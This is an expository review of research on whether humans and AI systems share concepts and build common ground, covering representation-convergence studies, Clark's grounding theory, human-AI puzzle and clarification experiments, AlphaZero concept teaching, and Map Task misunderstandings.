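Natural latents suggest why some goals should survive a change in an agent's model of the world better than others. Temperature is close to a natural latent of a gas. If quantum physics makes the same predictions about two chunks of the gas and explains the connection between them, then its variables must determine the temperature, even if they include no atoms. A goal about temperature would therefore survive the change, though the programmers' definition of that goal would not. The same argument does not apply to a goal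 about the position of one particular atom.

### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue that people must align their concepts with those of AI systems before they can align values. In an example they borrow from developmental psychology, a young child watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall glass holds more. An adult and the child may both want fair shares and still quarrel over the juice, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

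They also mention a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. On their account, the car's software only had a concept of crossing a street at a crosswalk. It needed to classify the person in the road as a pedestrian, not to be taught that pedestrians' lives matter more than arriving on time.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem for systems that infer what people want from what they do. Suppose a drone watches Ines walk an extra mile to cross a river, although there is a footbridge nearby. If the drone assumes that her map includes the footbridge, it will conclude that she dislikes footbridges or enjoys the walk. If it considers that her map may leave the footbridge out, it has the better explanation that she didn't know the footbridge was there.

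The 2023 paper's remedy is to infer concepts and values together, which weakens the claim that one must come before the other. The drone can't work out Ines's map without some idea of what she wants, because her route is evidence about both. So aligning concepts is better seen as a necessary part of aligning values than as an earlier stage. It isn't enough on its own, since two adults with the same concept of volume can still disagree about who deserves the juice.

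### Do AI systems converge on one representation?

Researchers have tried to measure whether AI systems arrive at similar concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks recover the reality behind them.

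A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Two networks may use different numbers, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each places close together. They took photographs and captions from Wikipedia and gave the photographs to vision models and the captions to language models. For each photograph they found the ten nearest others, did the same for its caption, and counted how many items appeared on both lists. The score is the average share of common neighbours:

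score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours (ten in this test), and Nₐ(i) and N_b(i) are the two models' lists for item i. Better language models had higher scores. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the models that did well on many tasks also resembled one another more.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and different events never produce the same ones. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Up to a constant, the similarity such a network should learn for two observations a and b is

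K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur close together. Since images and captions match events one to one, both have the same probabilities and the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no caption conveys what it is like to watch a total eclipse. They also leave open how to interpret their highest score for language and vision, which was only 0.16 out of 1.

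*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge on the world's events and their probabilities, because those aren't a representation. But the objection seems to be mostly about wording, since Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint as a representation of those probabilities.

Criticisms of the measurements have been more damaging. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can seem more alike by chance. Networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers score higher on some measures even when their representations are unrelated. Networks with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched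 the photographs, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only similarity above nearly all of the shuffled results.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they measured similarity by the overall arrangement of the points, but stayed near 0.85 when they measured it by shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between items, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

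Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even nearest neighbours match closely between vision and language models. The original test used only 1,024 items, so the nearest neighbour of a car might be any other car. In a large set, a vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. With ten neighbours, one pair of models scored 0.135 on 1,024 items and 0.008 on 15 million. The score stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the set. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

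They also gave language models longer captions, to test whether missing information explained the gap. Agreement with vision models improved but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances, it still reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Recent language models that did better on reasoning tests also resembled vision models less than the 2024 trend predicted.

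In the latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies conflict partly because they use criteria of different strength. Two models that agree on the distances between items must also agree on every item's neighbours, but they can agree on the neighbours and still disagree on the distances. Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85, largely because the chance level for the best match rises with model size. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the correction did not change the direction of the trend. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement "remains open".

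They attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger set. This is correct, but the finding stands. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so models can agree at that scale, but vision and language models mostly don't.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested whether models agree on relations other than distance. One test connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then measured how many links two models shared. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its single nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one. The best-supported claim is therefore only that vision and language models agree about which things belong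 together in broad groups. That might be enough for two agents who want to share a model of the hills to tell huts from streams, but not to tell one hut from another.

### Comparing human and model concepts

All these tests compare AI systems with one another. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people, using three psychological studies from the 1970s in which people had rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example.

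A standard algorithm sorted each model's representations of the items into as many groups as there were human categories. A score of 0 meant the groups matched the human categories no better than chance, and 1 meant they were identical. The models averaged about 0.55 when each was scored at its best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

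The models did much worse on typicality. The researchers ranked items by how close each one's representation was to that of its category name, then compared this ranking with people's typicality ratings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Most models scored below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that were best at sorting items into categories tended to do worse on typicality.

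Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress information more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. They scored each set of categories on two things added together: how much information an item's category gives about which item is meant, and how spread out the items in each category are. The models' groups scored better than the human ones. But the researchers seem to have measured spread in the models' own representations, where the sorting algorithm is designed to find groups with little spread. If so, the models' groups would score better almost by design, and the comparison would provide little evidence about human minds.

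The typicality result is more informative, though it may depend on the method. A model doesn't necessarily use the closeness of "robin" to "bird" in its first layer to answer a question about birds. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, instead used the probabilities models assigned to text to determine which of two items they treated as more typical. The models did better when people clearly preferred one of the items. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, improved by almost 20% from the pairs with the weakest human preference to those with the strongest. So models' predictions contain at least some information about typicality.

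Context also helps. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived representations from Llama 3 70B using a suitable context for each concept. These representations matched human categories more clearly than older methods that give each word a fixed representation. In tests on 52 combinations of category and feature, they could also predict ratings that depend on which feature people are asked about.

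*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) asked people and models which of two words is closer to a third. In some cases where people agreed strongly with one another, every model made the other choice. People matched "cat" with "meow" where the models chose "rat", and "dryer" with "lint" where the models chose "dishwasher". People may sometimes judge closeness by association and models by type, but the researchers warn that they have too few examples for a firm conclusion.

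Models sometimes reproduce patterns in human judgments about subjects they have learned only from text. People judge two notes less similar the further apart they are, except that notes an octave apart seem alike. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports the same exception in the ratings of GPT-3, which was never trained on sound. GPT-4's ratings arranged colours and consonants much as people's ratings do. Human writing evidently preserves much of the structure of human perception.

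Shani and colleagues could not include the strongest systems of 2025, because comparing internal representations requires access that companies don't give to their closed models. Later models might match people's sense of typicality better, though the success of the small BERT model suggests that size alone won't be enough.

### The same shape without the same reference

Even if studies found a perfect match between a person's similarity judgements and a model's, this would not by itself show that the two refer to the same things. If two valleys had exactly the same layout, Ines's table of distances between landmarks in one would be identical to Tom's table for the other. But the tables would describe different landmarks, so a rescuer who followed Tom's directions in Ines's valley would be searching the wrong valley.

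In the experiments on photographs and captions, researchers paired each photograph with its caption themselves. Some methods try to infer the pairing solely from how each model arranges the items relative to one another, which works only if the arrangement is distinctive. Koepke and colleagues report that such methods have succeeded in restricted settings, such as with a hundred categories of images, but don't scale to realistic data. So a rich enough structure can help determine what a model's representations refer to, but the structures in existing systems don't yet match closely enough for this to work in general.

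Matching photographs to captions doesn't show what a system has picked out in the photographs. Rane and colleagues mention a classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background. If every wolf in a test stands in snow and no other animal does, a system that detects snow will group the pictures exactly as one that detects wolves does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that two representations can share a structure on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere, so any claim of convergence applies only to the inputs tested.

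Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If a state in a system responds both to wolves and to huskies in the snow, it might mean "wolf" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might mean "wolf or snowy husky" and always be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of structural similarity can't settle such questions, and suggests examining how a system uses its representations in tasks. In this example, a researcher could show the system a wolf on grass and an empty field of snow, and check which one makes it warn of a wolf.

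No such test could distinguish "wolf" from "undetached wolf part", and for the same reason, the difference could never mislead anyone who acts on the warning. Ines should care whether the warning refers to wolves or to snow, but she doesn't need to settle Quine's question about undetached parts.

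## Building and repairing a model in conversation

If Ines suspects that Tom means something different by "the hut", she can ask him which hut he means without having to analyse his concepts. Conversation lets agents find mismatches as they come up and settle only the ones that affect what they are doing.

### Two accounts of common ground

Beginning in the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker analysed conversation in terms of what the speakers take for granted. A proposition belongs to their common ground if they all accept it for the purposes of the conversation, all believe that they all accept it, and so on. The "context set" is the set of states of the world in which everything in the common ground is true. A speaker who asserts something proposes to shrink this set. If Ines says that the hiker hasn't crossed the river and Tom doesn't object, their context set shrinks from nine squares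 to six.

Acceptance is weaker than belief. Tom may doubt the ranger's report but go along with it so they can plan the morning. Speakers can also add something to the common ground without asserting it. If Ines says that her brother is bringing the rope, Tom will normally take it as given that she has a brother.

The psychologist Herbert Clark wanted to know what evidence people have that something is common ground. Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, set out his definition, which develops David Lewis's idea of a public event. A proposition p is common ground if there is some state of affairs s such that:

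1. everyone has the information that s holds;
2. s indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
3. s indicates to everyone that p.

If two people sitting together see a dark cloud approach, s is the cloud and p is that rain is coming. Something said in a conversation can also serve as s. In another example, Alice mentions a wall with a picture on it, and Bob calls it the street art near the station. When Alice agrees and carries on, they have settled which wall she meant and that the picture is art, not vandalism.

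### Presenting, accepting, checking and repairing

Clark called the process of adding to common ground "grounding". One person presents something, such as a description of a place. The other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "OK" or a relevant next remark. An unsure listener checks by asking a question, and anyone who notices a misunderstanding can repair it. If Tom reports a print "by the hut", Ines may ask whether he means the one with the tin roof. He says he means the stone one, and she says she will start there. Her reply shows Tom that the repair worked, which completes the exchange.

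*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews two principles that Clark and Susan Brennan discussed in 1991. People stop grounding once they understand each other well enough for their current purpose, and they try to minimize their combined work. So a speaker will often give a rough description and let the listener ask about it, because perfecting the description would take longer.

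A question is worth asking when it takes less time than guessing would waste on average. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 20% chance that she has the wrong hut in mind, and asking takes a minute. If she would lose two hours by walking to the wrong hut, guessing wastes 24 minutes on average, so she should ask. If Tom can see her set off and call her back within two minutes, guessing wastes only 0.4 minutes on average, so she should just go. Asking few questions can therefore be a sign of efficiency when mistakes are easy to see and quick to fix.

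Silence is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues simulated a population whose members pass on competing pieces of information, such as slang words, and form beliefs about which ones others know. When senders often missed replies and treated silence as rejection, the whole population tended to end up with one common ground. When they treated silence as acceptance and there were many pieces of information to choose from, common ground collapsed. The simulated agents follow much simpler rules than people do, but the result suggests why people look for positive evidence that others have understood them.

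In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs showed how two people build up names in this way. The two students in each of eight pairs sat on either side of a screen with the same 12 tangram figures, which are abstract shapes made from simple geometric pieces. A "director" described the figures so that a "matcher" could put the other set in the same order, and they did this six times with the figures in different orders. Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end said only "the ice skater".

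The short name worked because the pair had developed it together. Matchers asked questions, offered their own descriptions and signalled when they had understood. Someone who came in during the sixth round would have heard the same words but might well have picked the wrong figure.

### Three tests of a jointly built model

An observer can test whether two agents have built a model jointly by asking three questions:

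1. Does each agent change the other's model? Repeating a partner's words is easy, so it is better to compare both agents' predictions before and after they talk, including predictions about cases they didn't discuss.
2. Does either agent notice a mismatch? An experimenter can create one, for instance by giving Ines a map that is one row out, and see whether anyone asks or objects before acting on it.
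3. Does the repair last? The experimenter can return later with a problem that depends on the correction, without mentioning it.

The tangram pairs did well on all three, at least within a session and for something as small as a set of names.

*Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes criteria for AI systems that are "thought partners" and not just tools. The system should understand the person, including the person's goals, limits and false beliefs. The person should be able to understand the system. Both should understand the world accurately and share a representation of the task. Collins and colleagues doubt that training ever larger models on human data will reliably produce such partners. They recommend building systems that contain explicit models of the person and the world and update them by Bayesian inference.

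These criteria describe a good partner, while the three tests describe how a model came about. A mountain guide who knew the hills perfectly, knew exactly what Ines believed and explained everything clearly would meet the criteria very well. But if the guide had nothing to learn from her about the hills, the two would not have built their map together. Two people can also build an inaccurate map together, which could pass the tests but would fail the criteria. The criteria are more useful for choosing a partner, and the tests for finding out whether a person's knowledge has any effect on the system.

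In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, a 2026 continuation, Collins, Wong and colleagues consider collaborations that last for months or years. They observe that long-term partners invent specialized vocabularies and revise their goals together, whereas most formal models of communication assume a fixed list of things to say. They also want researchers to measure more than success at a task, for example whether people found the work fair or fun. Whether repairs last matters more in these long collaborations, because partners who had to renegotiate every term each day would never develop a vocabulary.

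### Solving puzzles with GPT-4.1

Poelitz and colleagues adapted an earlier puzzle experiment with pairs of people to study common ground between a person and an AI system. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must recreate the pattern from the Helper's instructions. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same four pieces in different arrangements, so names they agreed on in one puzzle would be useful in the next.

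The researchers paired each of 40 people in the UK with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced, to work together by text. Half of the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's progress after each move. The researchers recorded whether the final pattern exactly matched the target, how many words the partners used and what they called the pieces. They used GPT-5.2 to label each message as a presentation, a clarification, a repair or an acceptance.

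Pairs with the shared view solved significantly more puzzles. In earlier studies, pairs of people without a shared view compensated by talking more. Here, pairs without one used about as many words as pairs with one, and clarifications and repairs were less common. Accuracy didn't improve significantly over the four puzzles in either condition.

People's names for the pieces became shorter, as the tangram names had, but GPT-4.1's did not. People soon said "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept repeating "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". Most of the descriptions came from GPT-4.1 alone, and the number that both partners used fell over time. But some people did adopt the piece numbers that GPT-4.1 mentioned in its messages as a Worker, although they had to look them up or remember them. The numbers came from the code that GPT-4.1 used to move the pieces. Poelitz and colleagues also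 mention two 2026 studies, by Jones and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, in which people and AI systems did converge on names for objects. They warn, however, that a model can produce this effect by repeating words already in the conversation.

The pairs handled mismatches poorly. In one conversation without a shared view, a person asked GPT-4.1 whether a piece was in the right place. It replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next step without asking for a description. In another, a person told GPT-4.1 to turn a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction for the same piece in the next puzzle. The researchers count this as a forgotten repair. That may be too harsh, because the arrangement had changed and the piece might not have needed turning again, but a partner who was keeping track could have asked whether it did.

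The study included no pairs of two people, so it can't show how much of this was due to GPT-4.1. Earlier experiments often used speech, and people typing to a stranger might also stop asking questions. With ten people in each combination of role and view, the study could also have missed a modest improvement. The best-supported result is that pairs did better when the Helper could see what the Worker had done. The shared picture let them find errors they were missing in conversation.

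### How often language models ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of ordinary use to measure how often language models check what people mean. It compares two sets of conversations between people and OpenAI's models with a set in which a person played the assistant. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label the grounding acts, after checking a sample of its labels against their own.

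| Share of messages | With an AI assistant | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or gives a clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for or gives a clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User repairs a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasize that people clarified three times as often as language models and asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions. But these figures compare users with assistants, who have different jobs. Human assistants clarified no more often than AI assistants. Users had to correct the AI assistants six times as often as the human ones, however, so the same rate of clarification was much less adequate for the AI assistants. The comparison between human and AI assistants is still rough, because the human assistants handled a narrower range of requests.

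Misunderstandings also came in clusters. In one set of conversations, a user's first message had a 12% chance of being an attempt to fix a misunderstanding, for instance by rewording an earlier request. After one such attempt, the chance that the user's next message would be another rose to 30%. One failure may cause the next, but the same pattern would appear if some requests were hard to explain.

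The researchers then trained a small model to forecast from a user's first message whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or add something. They used its most confident correct forecasts to select 1,740 requests for a test called RIFTS. A model passes if it asks for clarification or follows up when the forecast calls for it, and does neither otherwise. Choosing at random would score 33%. The models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 23%. They passed on 96% of the requests that needed no clarification or follow-up, but on only 2% of the rest.

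When the researchers used the forecasts to tell a small Llama model when to ask a clarifying question, its score rose to 54%. This shows that the model could ask suitable questions but didn't do so unprompted. The gain may be smaller in practice, since similar forecasts determined which requests were in the test. Some of the answers scored as correct are also debatable. For example, the correct reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarifying question, though many people would rather have a list of causes first.

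*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) complicates the comparison further. In the conversations it studied, people asked no questions about the phrases that experts marked as ambiguous about location. They guessed and carried on. Language models given the same conversations asked more questions if they had been trained to reason before answering or were prompted to reason step by step. An early Llama model asked 276 questions without such a prompt and 303 or 327 with one, though not all of these concerned the ambiguous phrases. Reasoning may therefore lead models to ask more questions, but OpenAI's o3-mini, the reasoning model in Shaikh and colleagues' test, did no better than the others.

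An assistant that asks about everything would be as poor a partner as one that never asks. The people who guessed relied on being able to notice and fix a mistake later. When an assistant writes a long report from a wrong guess, the mistake takes a lot of work to fix by the time anyone can notice it, and misunderstandings that neither side notices are worse.

### Does a language model represent common ground at all?

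Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, claims that language models have a more basic problem than their habits of asking, because they have no stable representation of common ground. He treats common ground as the overlap between the speakers' world models, including their models of society and of each other's minds. He argues that reliable AI systems will need an explicit representation of it, built with conventional software or symbolic AI and not with neural networks.

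Worden objects to neural networks because nobody can make a manageable theory of one. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests would give no assurance about the next multiplication, because nobody knows of a general rule that the table follows. By contrast, engineers can prove that a pocket calculator's method works for any pair of numbers. Worden thinks a neural network is like the table, because a full theory of it would have to list billions of connection strengths.

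This argument supports a weaker conclusion than his claim about common ground. A network may represent something reliably even if nobody can prove that it does. A theory of the network also doesn't have to list every connection. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature without listing its atoms, and researchers have used probes to find the board position inside networks trained on Othello. People can't inspect each other's brains either, yet the tangram pairs relied on names with no evidence for those names except that they had worked before.

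Still, Worden is right to ask for stability. A language model can usually read the whole conversation, and that text doesn't change. But the transcript includes mistakes as well as their corrections, rejected proposals, and remarks that nobody took up. To know the current common ground, a system must work out which of these still stand. GPT-4.1's trouble keeping track of the puzzles suggests that it did this unreliably. An explicit record that both partners can see would make such failures easier to find, whether or not a neural network helps maintain it.

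### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It plays better than any person, so it is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found signs of such concepts in another strong chess network. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may use other concepts, or they may just drop information that the network no longer needs to choose a move.

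In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint 2023, final version in PNAS 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of a position. The researchers compared its internal activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along worse ones. They then used an optimization method to find directions in that activity that distinguished the two, involving as few of the network's internal quantities as possible, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

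Most candidate concepts were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They also trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept. They judged a concept teachable if the weaker version then chose moves more like the full program's in new positions involving that concept.

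Four top grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated a few of the concepts. Next they studied the moves and continuations AlphaZero preferred in those positions, without a verbal explanation of the idea behind them. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often on these than on the first set.

This is encouraging, but the study had only four grandmasters. If each had been as likely to do worse as to do better, all four would have improved by luck one time in 16. Each test had only about a dozen positions, so one or two moves could change a player's score noticeably. The study also had no comparison group that practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice or easier positions could explain some of the gain. The results support the claim that very strong players can learn something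 from AlphaZero's examples. They don't show how much ordinary players could learn, or whether the grandmasters used the ideas in later games.

A correct move also doesn't prove that a player learned AlphaZero's concept. A grandmaster might have found a different idea that recommends the same moves in these positions. More examples, including positions where the two ideas recommend different moves, would help to tell them apart.

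The grandmasters did not change AlphaZero either. It did not adjust to what confused them, and it would have played the same moves if they had rejected every one. The researchers alone chose which concepts people might grasp, and they presented these to the grandmasters after studying AlphaZero. The study is good evidence that knowledge can pass from an AI system to people, but it describes teaching rather than jointly building a model.

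### What remains after the conversation

In ordinary use, however, a person's correction often has no lasting effect on an AI system. A language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed while people use it, so if Ines tells an assistant that a bridge is gone, the correction may not outlast the conversation. Jain and Khurana (2026) point out in their research agenda, *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, that such systems may therefore learn something important in one session and contradict it in the next.

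Some assistants save notes and add them to later conversations. A note that the bridge is gone makes the correction last, as long as the assistant retrieves it when Ines plans a route and someone deletes it when the bridge is rebuilt. If Ines can read the note, she also has evidence of what the assistant will take for granted, which Clark's definition requires. A hidden note could improve the assistant's answers without giving her this evidence.

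Retraining changes the model for everyone. It suits facts about the bridge, if the developers collect Ines's correction and have reason to trust it. But one message among millions may make little difference, and Ines has no easy way to tell whether hers did. Retraining also doesn't suit most of what a pair builds up between them. If she and the assistant call one hut "the tin one", nobody else needs to learn that name, and it could mislead people who use it for another hut. A new version of the model may also interpret old notes differently. Ye and colleagues observe that people who have grounded something can reasonably expect it to hold when they next meet. An assistant's developers, however, can replace the model in the meantime.

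Jain and Khurana describe how a more lasting partnership might work. In their example, a physics student draws correct diagrams but explains Newton's third law wrongly, and an AI assistant suggests to her teacher that the vocabulary may be the problem. The teacher and the assistant test this together, the teacher changes her plan, and they record the result in a diagram of causes that either can inspect and edit. *A Research Agenda for Joint Epistemic Model Building* similarly proposes simulations that people would build and revise with a language model's help, but neither proposal has been tried.

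Jain and Khurana also sketch an objective for training such an assistant:

J ≈ E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

The first term is the expected reward from the task over time, where γ gives later rewards less weight. The distance between the assistant's world model and the person's is d_W, the distance between their goals is d_G, and the two λs set how heavily to penalize each. Nobody can measure these distances directly, so researchers would have to estimate them, for example from diagrams that both partners draw. An assistant could reduce d_W just by adopting whatever the person believes. Jain and Khurana reject this and want the assistant to dispute beliefs that conflict with strong evidence, but the formula by itself doesn't reward that.

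Two parties can build a model together even if one side's understanding changes more than the other's. A teacher who knows her subject may learn nothing new about it from a pupil, but if she finds out how the pupil misunderstands it and changes her explanation, they have jointly built a model of the pupil's difficulty. Their shared model of the subject itself came from her. A person and an AI system can likewise build one part of a model together while one of them supplies the rest.

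By this standard, an assistant that revises its plan when Ines corrects it, and whose questions lead her to revise hers, has built a model with her that lasts as long as the conversation. If only she remembers it afterward, it survives only as her model. A written map that both consult and correct could keep it shared, even if the assistant has to read the map afresh each time. People use logbooks for the same purpose, and a rescue team can share a written plan that nobody has memorized. But the assistant must also act on what it reads. If it reads the note about the bridge and still sends Ines across the river there, the written correction hasn't repaired their shared model.

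## How human and AI models come apart, and how they can agree on an error

People can correct a shared model only if someone notices that something is wrong. Two agents may use the same words for different things without realizing it. They may also agree completely and both be wrong, because they learned from each other or from the same source.

### The same words for different places

Much of the evidence about unnoticed mismatches comes from the HCRC Map Task, which Anne Anderson and colleagues published in 1991. A guide describes a route on one map to a follower, who tries to draw it on another. Neither can see the other's map. Some landmarks have different names on the two maps, some appear on only one, and some appear twice on the guide's map but once on the follower's. The collection contains 128 conversations about 16 pairs of maps.

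In one conversation, the guide's map has two places called "vast meadow", while the follower's has only the upper one. The guide mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asks whether it is a vast meadow, and the guide says yes. They seem to agree, but the follower is thinking of the upper meadow. When the follower says which landmarks their meadow lies below, the guide accepts this, and for a while both mean the upper meadow. Later the guide goes back to talking about the lower one, and the follower can't find it. Unlike an agent in an ontological crisis, both speakers have the concept they need and differ only about which meadow they mean.

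*Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) examined 13,077 references to landmarks in these conversations and recorded separately what each speaker took them to mean. Both speakers had the same landmark in mind in 72.1% of cases, and in 26.0% the listener had not yet settled on one. The remaining 1.8% were misunderstandings, in which the speakers had different landmarks in mind. The rate of misunderstanding was 0.2% for landmarks that were the same on both maps, 1.4% for those with different names, 3.2% for those on only one map and 12.0% for those that appeared twice on the guide's map. A missing landmark usually leads to a question, but when a landmark is duplicated, the follower can find one that seems to fit.

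The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the references, so these figures depend partly on its accuracy. One of the researchers checked 504 references from three conversations and found labelling errors in 5.6% of them. That is three times the overall misunderstanding rate of 1.8%, which is therefore only a rough estimate. The difference between 0.2% and 12.0% is more trustworthy because it is so large. GPT-5 also missed a misunderstanding that lasted for nearly half of one conversation, in which the guide had mistaken the finish for the start. The researchers suggest that because GPT-5 had information about both maps, it underestimated how much less each speaker knew.

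In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether models that read both text and images make a similar mistake. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B part of a conversation and asked it whether the speakers had the same landmark in mind. The table shows how often it answered correctly.

| What the model received | Speakers agreed | Listener had not settled | Speakers misunderstood each other |
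|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 59% | 69% | 47% |
| Conversation and both maps | 82% | 52% | 46% |
| Conversation and guide's map | 88% | 44% | 37% |
| Conversation and follower's map | 87% | 42% | 26% |

The maps made the model better at recognizing agreement and worse at recognizing that the speakers had not yet agreed. It seems to have treated a landmark both speakers could mean as one they had already agreed on. Written descriptions of the maps had much the same effect as pictures. The model did worst on misunderstandings when it had only one map, which is all a participant usually has. An assistant that has read Ines's notes but not Tom's is in the same position.

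One of the four other models that Li and colleagues tested showed the opposite tendency, becoming less likely to report agreement when it had the maps. All five models were small, and they could only observe other people's conversations, not ask questions. The researchers also scored them against labels from GPT-5, which may make some of the same mistakes.

Misunderstandings rarely last because people quickly repair them. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research in which people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. AI systems can remove opportunities for these repairs. An assistant that summarizes a message may leave out the hesitation that would have prompted a question. If one assistant writes a message and another summarizes it, perhaps nobody will compare the summary with what the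 sender meant. The paper also cites an experiment in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they knew that their partner was artificial. Researchers usually find misunderstandings because someone corrected them, so they are likely to miss those that nobody noticed.

An assistant could therefore reduce misunderstandings but increase the number that go unnoticed. Suppose 10 of every 100 messages between two teams cause a misunderstanding, and the teams catch nine of them. An assistant that writes more clearly might reduce the misunderstandings to six, but if the teams then catch only half, three go unnoticed instead of one. Abbaschian's framework suggests this possibility, but it is conceptual, and its evidence comes mainly from people, not from AI systems in use.

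Having the listener repeat a message word for word may not reveal a misunderstanding. In 1977 a pilot at Tenerife airport radioed that his plane was now at takeoff. He meant that it had begun its run, while the controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position, and 583 people died in the collision that followed. Repeating "at takeoff" would not have exposed the difference. The phrase "vast meadow" also hid a misunderstanding until the follower described where the meadow was. A useful check adds a detail that would be wrong if the listener had the wrong thing in mind. An assistant that sends Tom to "the hut" should therefore mention the tin roof or the stream beside it.

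### Conventions that people don't share

AI agents can also agree among themselves on a usage that people don't know about. Suppose search drones mark each square they finish with a letter, and work better when they all use the same one. If they settle on M and Ines reads it as "missed", the drones' models match each other but not hers.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether language models form such conventions. Each group, usually 24 copies of one model, played a naming game. At each step, a program picked two copies at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw a record of its last five turns and had the goal of maximizing its own points.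 Its prompt did not say that it belonged to a larger group, and the program shuffled the list of letters every time.

Whole groups settled on one letter within about 15 rounds with three of the four models (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Meta's Llama 3). Groups using the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. As in Lewis's account of convention, agents trying only to match one partner at a time produced a rule for the whole group.

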